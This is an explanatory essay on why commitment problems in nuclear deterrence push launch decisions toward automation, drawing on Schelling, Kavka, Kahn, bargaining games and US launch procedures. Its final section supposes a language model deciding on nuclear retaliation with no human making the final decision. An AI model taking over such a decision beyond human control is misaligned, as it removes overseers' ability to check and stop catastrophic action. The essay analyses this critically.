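# Why commitment problems push nuclear and military decisions toward automation

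## Background: nuclear threats and the people who would carry them out

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state relies on it to some degree. A state has to decide whether to carry out the threat only after the threat has failed to prevent an attack.

If the attack comes anyway, destroying the attacker's cities will not bring anyone back. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining shaped much of Cold War strategy, wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly", and that its only use, apart from sport and revenge, is to change what somebody does. Once a country lies in ruins, retaliation may change very little. Its surviving leader could still have reasons to fire, such as blunting a second wave or taking revenge. But the country's safety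 depended on the attacker expecting retaliation, and an attacker who expects the leader to hold back has less to fear.

This is a commitment problem, in which others doubt a threat or promise because its maker will later have reason not to carry it out. One remedy is to remove the maker's choice at that point, and a machine that launches by itself looks like the most thorough way to do that. Whether it would be depends partly on what people and machines already do between the first sign of an attack and a launch.

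### Threats, and why others believe them

Deterrence means using a threat to keep an enemy from doing something, as in NATO's threat to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Compellence means using a threat to make an enemy act or stop what it has started, as in the American demand in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. These definitions roughly follow War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College discussion of Schelling.

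Credibility is the other side's estimate of how likely the maker of a threat or promise is to carry it out. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling very tentatively drew a dividing line at the national border. Threats to defend the homeland are credible even if nobody voices them, while threats to fight abroad have to be made credible. When Churchill vowed to fight on the beaches, Schelling wrote, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking that this was the right policy. An American promise to risk New York for the sake of Paris was harder to make credible. Retaliation after an all-out nuclear attack fits this division badly, since it concerns the homeland but no longer defends it.

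Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. For example, a missile submarine at sea can still launch after warheads hit its home port. Mutual assured destruction means that two opponents each have enough second-strike capability to destroy the other. In the later Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could strike first and expect its own cities to survive. The commitment problem concerns whether a country that is able to retaliate would actually do so.

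Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Two states whose bombers are parked on known airfields may each think it riskier to wait out an ambiguous alarm than to strike, whereas states with safe submarines can wait. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to bring AI into its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. This is a prediction from theory, and he says the evidence to test it does not yet exist.

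### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications a state uses to receive warning of a nuclear attack and to decide on and order its own use of nuclear weapons. Outsiders know the American system best. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, drew up a timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) for one scenario, in which the president responds to a Russian missile attack before the missiles land.

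| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the missiles' heat and send the data to warning centres | Sensors and computers |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Duty officers |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and any advisers they can reach | Commanders |
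| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command sets out the threat, the options and a recommendation | A general or admiral |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; teams confirm the attack | Sensors, then duty officers |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The president |
| 17–20 | The president names an option; the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | The president, then duty officers |
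| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals | Launch crews |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Machinery |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate | |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire | Submarine crews |

Most of the work in the first minutes is automated, but officers judge what the signals mean. They check whether two sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The president does not have to wait for that agreement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) points out that, under enough time pressure, a president might order a launch before the ground radars have provided any data.

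The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may ask for advice but needs nobody's consent, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. But planners make many of the choices beforehand, and the briefcase kept near the president at all times holds a book of prepared strike options. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use quickly, and a former military aide compared the simplified list that replaced it to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president can reject every option on the list, or do nothing and wait. Planners can also build a new option during a crisis, though Knight-Boyle reports that there is only time to plan small strikes.

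After deciding to launch, the president uses a code on a card to confirm their identity. The Pentagon's command centre turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and the launch crews compare its codes with others in their safes. A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. The crews "vote" to launch by turning keys, and two votes are enough to fire the missiles, which cannot be recalled.

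Discretion, the freedom to decide in the moment whether to act, varies greatly along the chain of command. Warning officers have some, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used his in 1983 when he reported an apparent American attack as a malfunction. The president has nearly all the rest. People further down check that an order is authentic, and the law requires them to refuse an illegal one. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an unexpected order would prompt him to ask what was happening and why. He would have little time for those questions if missiles appeared to be in the air.

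### The minutes available, and two ways of coping with them

Launch on warning means launching missiles after sensors report an incoming missile attack but before it lands. The American policy term is "launch under attack." The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, traces the idea to the late 1950s, when it offered a middle course between striking first and absorbing an attack before retaliating. Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, observed in 1959 that sensors that could detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before losing them. A new radar network soon provided about fifteen minutes' warning.

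Missiles from Russian territory take around thirty minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Estimates vary on how much of that time the president has to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports a figure of less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three at best. Ronald Reagan, in his memoirs, quoted by Knight-Boyle, wrote of "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". These figures are closer than they seem, because Blair's timeline gives the president seven minutes, but radar confirmation may come as late as five minutes into them, so a president who insisted on waiting for it could have only two left.

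In Blair's timeline, only the silo-based missiles leave before Russian warheads land; the submarines start firing several minutes later. Launching quickly matters mainly for weapons in known locations and for a command system that the attack might cripple. A critique from inside the Carter administration (National Security Archive, 2019) accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but argued that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Defenders of the prompt option answer that it adds to deterrence and that a president can always choose to wait. That is true, but waiting may mean losing the silo missiles.

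An older way of coping with the shortage of time was pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower began in 1956 by allowing air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. According to Knight-Boyle, standing orders code-named Furtherance, in force from 1957 to 1968, called for an "automatic" full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders relied on human officers, rather than a machine, to launch the weapons.

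All of President Johnson's advisers at a meeting in October 1968 wanted those orders substantially revised, and he revised them. The last formal pre-delegation seems to have ended in 1992. According to Kehler, it ended because officials gradually saw that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Knight-Boyle adds that better warning and communications made the change possible, so in this case faster technology let the president take back decisions.

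### Four things that go by the name of automation

Horowitz notes that many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have been automatic since the 1960s. "Automatic" covers at least four functions, so the claim can sound alarming or trivial depending on which one the reader has in mind.

Automatic warning is the detection and tracking of possible launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current American systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the sensor data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, in the hope of reducing false tracks.

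Beyond detecting launches, software might advise a decision-maker by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment, or by comparing possible responses. The Pentagon has announced plans for technology that would combine data in this way. Agahi observes that spotting a launch is a different task from recognising a genuine threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

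Automatic transmission carries an order to the forces once someone has given it. A person has to activate the American launch message system, which then delivers the order to commanders in the field. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system combined automatic transmission with a transfer of launch authority to surviving officers.

Automatic launch is the remaining function. An automated launch system, once switched on, can launch weapons without a further human decision.

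Only automatic launch directly affects the commitment problem. Automated transmission addresses the risk that an attack will cut leaders off from their weapons, so it protects their ability to retaliate but doesn't change their willingness. Automated warning and advice also formally leave the choice with a person, but they can reduce that person's real control over it through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz adds that a state that completely trusted its warning algorithms might reduce or eliminate its watch officers, leaving nobody in a position to doubt an alarm.

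Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, objects to treating these functions as one. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he calls "no AI in NC3" (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications) a garbled version of what he and others wanted. He expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning, but he wants the decision to use the weapons to stay with the president.

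### Fixed rules and systems that learn

Any of the four functions can run on rules that a person wrote or on a model that a computer derived from data. A rule-based system follows if-then conditions, such as "if sensors detect nuclear explosions on national territory and contact with the leadership has been lost for an hour, then send the order." In machine learning, an algorithm finds patterns in training data supplied by engineers, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new cases, often giving a level of confidence with each result.

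An automated launch system does not need machine learning. It could follow a short list of conditions, which is useful for making a threat because the system's owner can write the list down and announce it. But the system would follow the same rules even in a situation its designers never imagined. A learned model may cope better with variety, but its behaviour is harder to state in advance. There is also no large set of past nuclear attacks to learn from, so, as Horowitz points out, developers would have to train the model on simulated data, which raises the risk of a flaw. The two approaches are easy to combine. A learned model could classify the sensor readings, and a fixed rule could trigger a launch if the model classified them as an attack. The rule would be clear, and all the uncertainty would be in the classification.

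### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The usual assurance about these systems is that a human will remain "in the loop", meaning that some step requires a person to act. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Under an American defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said it would keep a human in the loop while also using AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

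All of this fixes where a person must be present but does little to settle how much that person decides. A president with ten minutes and two independent sources of warning is in the loop, but so is one with two minutes and a single machine-made assessment, who may be doing little more than ratifying it. How much the person decides depends largely on whether they have information from outside the machine and on what happens if they do nothing. A system that waits for approval does nothing while its operator hesitates, whereas a system with an override (a way for a person to stop or reverse an automatic action) goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

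Even without AI, a human in the loop can have little power to stop a launch. Every missile officer who turns a launch key is a human in the loop, but two of a squadron's five two-officer crews are enough to launch all fifty of its missiles. The six officers in the other three crews could all refuse to turn their keys without preventing the launch.

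## Why giving up a choice can make a threat believable

Keeping a person in the loop preserves somebody's freedom to hold fire. In bargaining theory that freedom can be a weakness.

A small game shows why giving up a choice can make a threat believable. An attacker first chooses whether to attack. If it does, the defender chooses whether to yield or retaliate. The numbers measure how much better or worse each outcome is for each side than peace.

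| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender yields | 5 | −5 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

A loss of 5 might stand for a disputed province, and a loss of 100 for the destruction of the country. Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting from the last decision. Once an attack has happened, the defender loses 5 by yielding or 100 by retaliating, so it yields. The attacker can work this out beforehand. It expects to gain 5 by attacking and 0 by staying at home, so it attacks. This is the commitment problem, and repeating the threat to retaliate does not remove it.

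Now suppose the defender first installs a device that retaliates against any attack, that nobody can switch the device off, and that the attacker knows all this. The attacker would now lose 100 by attacking, so it doesn't attack, and the device never fires. The defender ends up with 0 instead of −5 because it gave up the option of not retaliating.

An attacker that has never heard of the device attacks as before, and the defender loses 100 instead of 5.

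These payoffs describe a limited attack, after which yielding is bearable. After an all-out nuclear attack, yielding might be worth −95 to the defender and retaliating −100. The defender would still prefer to yield, but only slightly, and a leader who wanted revenge would prefer to retaliate. So the commitment problem is clearest for threats to start a nuclear war over something smaller than national survival.

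### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1960) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

His main example is a house sale. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000, so swearing that he won't go above $16,000 is useless. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

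This is self-binding, which means deliberately removing one's own later options or attaching a penalty to them. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that binds its owner. But Schelling pointed out that the seller can get around it by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to cancel the bet. Most contracts of this kind only move the bargaining to somebody else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way. Part of a machine's appeal as a commitment device is that an enemy has nobody to bribe or persuade, provided that its owner has not kept a way to turn it off.

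In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the idea to military threats. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat if the enemy keeps advancing, which encourages the enemy to keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy must decide how to deal with opponents who can only fight. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland from which they could hardly have withdrawn under fire. The move committed him to defending the island and, in Schelling's view, probably committed the United States as well.

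Leaders have also simply claimed to have no choice. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues at the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling noted that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington at the time. In October 1962 President Kennedy similarly promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile was launched from Cuba. Schelling thought such displays could work, but he wanted a defence budget of $50 billion a year to buy something less dependent on a leader's temper.

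He wrote that if the United States could credibly arrange things so that it had to carry out a terrible threat, it would not be crazy to do so, provided the Soviets understood exactly what would follow from breaking the rules and were in control of themselves. Both conditions depend on the adversary, so no improvement to the defender's machine can guarantee them.

### Rules and discretion in economic policy

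Economists found the same problem in government policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a government that makes the best available choice at every point can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If everyone knew that the government would never provide it, nobody would want to live on the flood plain, so no houses would be built there.

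The builders are in the attacker's position, and the government is the defender who yields. Inflation works in a similar way. If firms and workers trusted a government's promise of low inflation and set wages accordingly, the government could raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Firms and workers expect this and set higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because a plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

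Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow to change. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before new monetary and fiscal rules passed by Congress take effect. They made an exception for emergencies, which is sensible for a central bank. But a nuclear attack is always an emergency, so a retaliation rule with the same exception would leave the president as free as before to decide whether to retaliate. Sticking to the rule after a nuclear attack would also do far more harm than letting some houses flood, as the flood plain rule may require, because it would add a second catastrophe to the first.

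### How likely retaliation has to be

So far the defender has either certainly yielded or certainly retaliated. Real attackers are less sure. Let *r* be the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, which is the threat's credibility. The attacker gains 5 with probability 1 − *r* and loses 100 with probability *r*, so on average attacking is worth

5(1 − *r*) − 100*r* = 5 − 105*r*.

This falls below 0, the value of staying at home, once *r* exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%. Even a threat with a 95% chance of being empty would therefore stop this attacker. Schelling showed more generally that the chance of retaliation has to exceed 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the attacker's loss from retaliation divided by its gain from an unanswered attack. Here *X* is 20, so the threshold is 1/21.

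Binding the defender to retaliate helps in this game because it raises *r*, the chance of retaliation, from 0 to 1. But *r* only has to exceed 4.8% to deter the attacker, and it may already be higher than that with a human defender. A real leader might retaliate out of anger, or mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 10%, it already has reason not to attack, and deterrence doesn't require the certainty a machine would add.

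The threshold varies widely with the attacker's circumstances. Some attackers also have something to lose by waiting, such as a government that expects to be overthrown or believes its enemy is about to strike.

| Gain from an unanswered attack | Loss expected from waiting | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0 | 33% |
| 5 | 20 | 24% |
| 5 | 50 | 52% |

So the case for removing human doubt is stronger against an ambitious or desperate attacker, although a desperate leader might not make this kind of calculation.

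Threatening a small chance of retaliation can also be better than threatening certain retaliation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attack will happen whatever the defender threatens, perhaps because the warning never arrived or because the attacker can't control its own forces. Threatening certain retaliation then gives the defender an average loss of 10, twice the loss of 5 it would suffer if it made no threat. Threatening a 5% chance of retaliation would stop the same calculating attackers, and the average loss would be slightly under 1. With these payoffs, certain retaliation is worth threatening only if the chance of an attack despite the threat is below 5%, while a 5% chance of retaliation is worth threatening if that chance is below about 51%.

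This argument follows Schelling, who warned that it assumes the risk of failure doesn't depend on the size of the threat. If attackers vary in how much danger they will accept, as burglars do, a bigger threat will stop more of them.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A government can't create the 5% risk just by being vague. The defender in the game can announce that it might retaliate, but after an attack it still prefers −5 to −100, so it yields. Schelling argued that someone who says he may act admits that the decision is still his, and the opponent can guess what he will decide. The risk has to come from something the threatener doesn't fully control.

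Schelling thought that crises involve plenty of chance. Sensors give false alarms and officers panic. Even an orderly government's decision may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies the staff have finished. For this reason, he thought a small war between great powers could deter partly by raising the chance of a large one. A country that threatens all-out war has to fight it or be exposed as bluffing if its enemy goes ahead anyway. If it instead threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, it has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war even when the threat fails.

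Brinkmanship is pressing an adversary by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. Schelling compared it to standing on a curved slope, roped to the opponent, where each step down makes it more likely that both will slip. He contrasted this with threatening to jump off a cliff, a threat the opponent has little reason to believe.

He also imagined a machine for this purpose, a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel and a device that will provoke total war if a particular combination comes up. The wheel spins once a day, at odds the Russians know, until they meet the owner's demands, and the owner can't stop it. A box that was certain to start the war immediately would be useless, because it would kill everyone before the Russians could comply. A small risk gives them time, though the risk accumulates. At 1% a week, the rate in another of his examples, the chance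 of disaster reaches about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

Retaliation can be automatic without being certain, although the phrase "automatic retaliation" suggests both. The box is fully automatic, but it creates only a small chance of destruction. In principle, a state could build a retaliation machine with a 5% chance of firing, which would bind the state to its threat without making destruction certain.

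In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) treats the black box as a model for automated nuclear launch. A machine with a known response leaves an adversary less to guess about, and the threat no longer depends on a leader staying resolute. He adds that a state may lose less prestige by backing down when the danger comes from outside both sides, since the crisis is then less of a test of wills. But he concludes that the risks outweigh any likely bargaining advantage. A cyberattack might stop the machine from firing when it should, or a third party might trigger a launch by faking an attack.

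Schelling's black box is dangerous every day until the enemy gives in, whereas the designers of a retaliation machine would want it to do nothing until an attack. The machine resembles the box only to the extent that it can fire by mistake.

That possibility also weakens the threat. Schelling observed that a threat of destruction needs an implied promise of safety for an enemy who complies. In the game, a 5% chance of retaliation makes attacking worth −0.25 to the attacker. If the chance of the defender's weapons going off unprovoked were more than 1 in 400, waiting would be worth less than that, and the attacker would do better to attack.

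*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an earlier article by Johnson, raises the broader objection that existing theories of deterrence do not apply once intelligent machines take part. It argues that deterrence requires both sides to be rational, the adversary to believe in the defender's ability and resolve, and each side to understand the other's threats and assurances. The game assumes all of this. The article acknowledges that the discussion is largely speculative, since nobody has yet seen AI affect deterrence in a real crisis. The objection also seems to apply less to a simple machine that follows a published rule than to a learned system whose behaviour its builders struggle to predict.

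### Kavka's paradox

A leader might sincerely intend to retaliate instead of relying on chance to make the threat believable. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that a rational and decent leader can't do this. He described a country that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. The country can't rely on bluffing, because the enemy would probably find out. Kavka admitted that bluffing is usually a promising option, so few real situations may fit his description exactly.

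One of his three conclusions was that it can be right to intend to do something wrong, although most people think that such an intention is itself wrong. The intention itself can prevent the attack, and if it does, nobody does the wrong thing.

The next conclusion matters most for automation. A person who is both rational and moral cannot form the intention to retaliate. She can swear to do it, but that is only *trying* to intend it. To intend something rationally, a person has to see good enough reasons for doing it, and she knows that when the time came she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. A vengeful leader could form the intention easily. The final conclusion is therefore that it might be right for a good leader to corrupt herself, through some programme of re-education, into the kind of person who would retaliate.

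Kavka mentioned a less strange solution, which strategists had already discussed. The defender can hand retaliation over to people known to be eager to punish the attacker, or to a machine programmed to do it. The machine can retaliate without having reasons or intentions. The leader only has to intend to build it and switch it on, and she can have excellent reasons to do so because the attack can still be prevented when she makes that choice.

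Whoever builds a retaliation machine is still responsible for building it. Kavka does not discuss this directly, but two of his distinctions are relevant. He judges forming an intention separately from carrying it out, and building a machine is likewise an act with its own consequences. He also distinguishes deliberately running a risk of killing, as when someone speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, from risking that one will later kill deliberately, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang. The machine's builder resembles the driver, but puts millions of lives at risk.

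Kavka assumed that when the stakes are enormous, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as it carries no more than a small risk of doing something inherently evil. By that standard, the machine might be justified if it were very unlikely to fire and nothing safer would prevent the attack. The machine would be hard to justify if the ordinary chance of human retaliation already deterred the attacker. A stricter morality that forbids imposing grave risks on innocent people would rule it out in both cases. Johnson also objects that the just war tradition requires a proper authority to decide on war, and a fully automatic launch has no such authority behind it. Someone could reply that the authority decided when it switched the system on, but it would then have decided on a war whose circumstances it could not know.

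The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the paradox. In a 1984 paper he argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out, even though doing so makes things worse at the time. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but praised Gauthier for separating the paradoxical cases of deterrence from the rest. Retaliation that would blunt a second wave of missiles, for instance, has an ordinary purpose and so isn't paradoxical. If Gauthier was right, a clear-headed leader could bind herself by reasoning alone, but the attacker would still have to believe that she agreed with him and would retaliate after her cities were destroyed.

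### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, an American research institute, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a device costing perhaps $10 billion that could destroy all human life. It would be deep underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

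Kahn used this Doomsday Machine to test what people want from a deterrent. He said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on the first four. It threatens everyone, no appeal to mercy can stop it, and its simplicity makes it easy to understand. Kahn thought engineers could also make the risk of an accident low.

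Kahn rejected it because of the last property. A government has to consider what happens if deterrence fails, and in that case the machine would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. He objected to the scale of the threat as well as the automation. Replacing the computer with a trigger controlled by leaders would not have satisfied him, since he doubted that any country would pay to give a few people that power over the whole world. He then applied the same objection to ordinary nuclear forces, asking how many people it is acceptable to risk to prevent an attack if risking everyone on Earth is unacceptable.

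Schelling gives an example of an automatic threat with a small penalty. A threat to shoot rioters from a tank is too severe to be believed, because the crew probably won't fire. So the army fitted tanks with mildly electrified bumpers, which are credible because the shock is automatic, and which do little harm if someone touches one by mistake. Automation is easy to accept when the penalty is small, but an automated nuclear threat carries the most severe penalty there is.

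### The argument in six premises

The case that commitment problems push nuclear and military decisions toward automation has six premises:

1. Some threats that would protect a state fail unless the state binds itself to carry them out.
2. They fail because someone will be free to decide at the time, and the adversary expects that person to hold back.
3. A machine removes this discretion more completely than a law, a reputation or a human delegate can.
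4. Adversaries can tell that the machine exists, that it works and what would trigger it.
5. The added deterrence is worth more than the cost of errors and of being unable to change course.
6. When one state automates, its rivals have reason to do the same.

The game supports the first two, using payoffs chosen for that purpose. Surveys can test whether people judge automatic threats the same way. The game assumes the third and fourth, and its device never makes a mistake. The sixth is about what happens when both sides bind themselves, which a game with one defender can't show.

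The fifth premise depends heavily on what the machine replaces. If it replaces a leader who would certainly yield, it spares the defender a loss of 5, so it is worth having only if the chance of an accident with a loss of 100 is below 5%. If the attacker already gives the leader a 10% chance of retaliating, the machine prevents no further loss in this game, and any added risk of an accident leaves the defender worse off.

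## What a machine adds to laws, reputations and human delegates, and whether an adversary can tell

Long before computers, leaders bound themselves by staking their reputations, stationing soldiers in an enemy's path, signing treaties and letting subordinates act without asking. A machine that might launch nuclear weapons by mistake is worth that risk only if it does something these methods can't and the enemy can tell that it is there.

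### Tying hands and sinking costs

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. She can tie her hands by arranging to suffer later if an enemy challenges her and she backs down. Leaders usually do this by making the threat in public, which creates audience costs, the support they would lose by not following through. Or she can sink costs by paying immediately for something like a troop mobilisation, money she can't recover whatever she does later.

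Suppose again that the defender loses 5 if it yields to a limited attack and 100 if it retaliates. If it spends 3 on extra missiles beforehand, these losses become 8 and 103, so it still yields. The spending can only help as evidence, because an attacker who isn't sure what sort of government it faces may reason that only a government willing to fight would have bought the missiles. Tying hands can change which option the defender prefers. If voters punish a leader who backs down, she loses 5 plus the punishment by yielding, and she prefers to retaliate once the punishment exceeds 95.

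On this scale, the destruction of the country is a loss of 100, and losing an election is far below 95. After an all-out attack, yielding is already a loss of 95, so the punishment would only have to exceed 5, but there may be few voters left to impose it.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to work in every real crisis.

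Few real signals belong entirely to one kind. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it sinks costs, while running it brings what he calls installment costs, which continue whatever the enemy does and include the risk of an accident or a loss of control. An automated launch system would be a similar mixture, with a launch rule that also ties its owner's hands. In Quek's experiments, all three kinds of cost made a threat more believable only when they were high. (A fourth kind, which the signaller partly recovers by carrying out the threat, helped even when it was low.)

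A launch system without an override goes further than Fearon's tied hands, because it removes the option of backing down instead of penalizing it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this kind of arrangement a foreclosure guarantee. They examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. But a promise of restraint faces much the same difficulty as a threat of retaliation, since others have to believe that a state will later act against its own apparent interest.

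### What each device leaves open

The table compares the main commitment devices. A tripwire force is a small garrison abroad that could not stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would pressure their home government to join the war.

| Device | What is supposed to bind the state | Who can still undo it | What an adversary can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threat | Loss of support after backing down | The leader, by accepting the loss | The words, but not how much voters will care |
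| Tripwire force | Anger over dead soldiers | The leader, by withdrawing the troops or not avenging them | The troops, but not the reaction to their deaths |
| Alliance treaty | Damage to the state's reputation with other allies | The government, by reading the text loosely | The text, including its loopholes |
| Pre-delegation | Officers who can fire without asking | Leaders who can still reach the officers, and the officers themselves | Very little, unless the state reveals its orders |
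| Law | Legal and political penalties | Legislators, or a leader willing to break it | The text, but not whether a leader will obey it |
| Machine with an override | A launch rule | Its owner, until the launch | Perhaps the equipment, but not the program or the override |
| Machine without an override | A launch rule | Its owner, until the attack | Perhaps the equipment, but not the program or the missing override |

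Most of these devices leave someone free to hold back after the attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter thinks this is deliberate. In the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states care more about being able to stay out of "the wrong war" than about making every threat believable. He claims that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He also doubts that adversaries often expect the deaths of a small garrison to trigger a war of revenge.

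A law could order the president to retaliate, but somebody would have to enforce it against the president within minutes, during a nuclear attack.

Of the human alternatives, pre-delegation comes closest to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain that it can make a threat more believable by giving launch authority to someone less likely to be deterred by the prospect of mutual destruction. But the officer still has to decide whether to launch, and may be as reluctant as the president. Pre-delegation also raises the risk that an officer will launch without good reason.

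Fearon advised leaders to tie their hands where possible, but Reiter thinks they usually prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to back down. In his view, leaders avoid some hand-tying devices precisely because they would work, and a machine without an override is the clearest example.

### The case for the machine, and the choice that remains

An officer who receives a launch order may fear the enemy's reply, pity the people under the missiles or wonder whether the order is a mistake. A computer does none of this. Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, says that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." A programmer can, however, add something that serves the same purpose as an officer's doubts, such as a delay or a limit on casualties.

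But people still have to design the system, switch it on and, if it has an override, leave the override alone. Schwartz and Horowitz concede this and add that political leaders may dislike losing personal control. Leaders still have discretion, but they exercise most of it earlier, when the system is designed and switched on.

A leader who would never retaliate in person can have good reason to switch on a machine that retaliates automatically while an attack can still be prevented, as in Kavka's paradox. Her enemy then only has to believe that she has accepted some risk of killing millions of people for nothing by accident, rather than that she would choose to do it.

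Even this may be hard to believe, because the more dangerous people think such machines are, the less likely it seems that a sensible government is running one.

An override can undo the commitment. If the leader can stop the launch after the attack, she will prefer losing 5 to losing 100, and the attacker knows this. The commitment survives only if the override is too slow to stop the launch, for example if it takes an hour and the machine fires in ten minutes. But a fast override is also the obvious protection against a false alarm, so adding this protection weakens the commitment.

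If the machine's off switch works only in peacetime, an enemy could announce an attack for the following week and dare the owner to leave the machine on. This would work only if the owner believed the announcement.

A state's intentions can also change because new officials take over or existing ones change their minds, which Patell and Guest call a "type shift" problem. A launch rule has an advantage over a leader's word because it can outlast the leader who approved it, but her successor also inherits the ability to switch it off.

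### A rule and a machine that judges

A frozen decision is one that somebody has fixed beforehand in a rule or machine and that nobody can revise when the situation arises. An example is "Launch if three nuclear explosions occur on our territory within an hour." The owner can tell an enemy the rule, so the enemy knows what to avoid.

Suppose a state replaces this rule with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model receives sensor readings and diplomatic messages, and its instructions are to retaliate if the situation warrants it. No person makes the final decision, but the state still has not committed itself to a particular response, because whether to retaliate remains undecided when the attack comes. The leader has only passed her discretion to the model.

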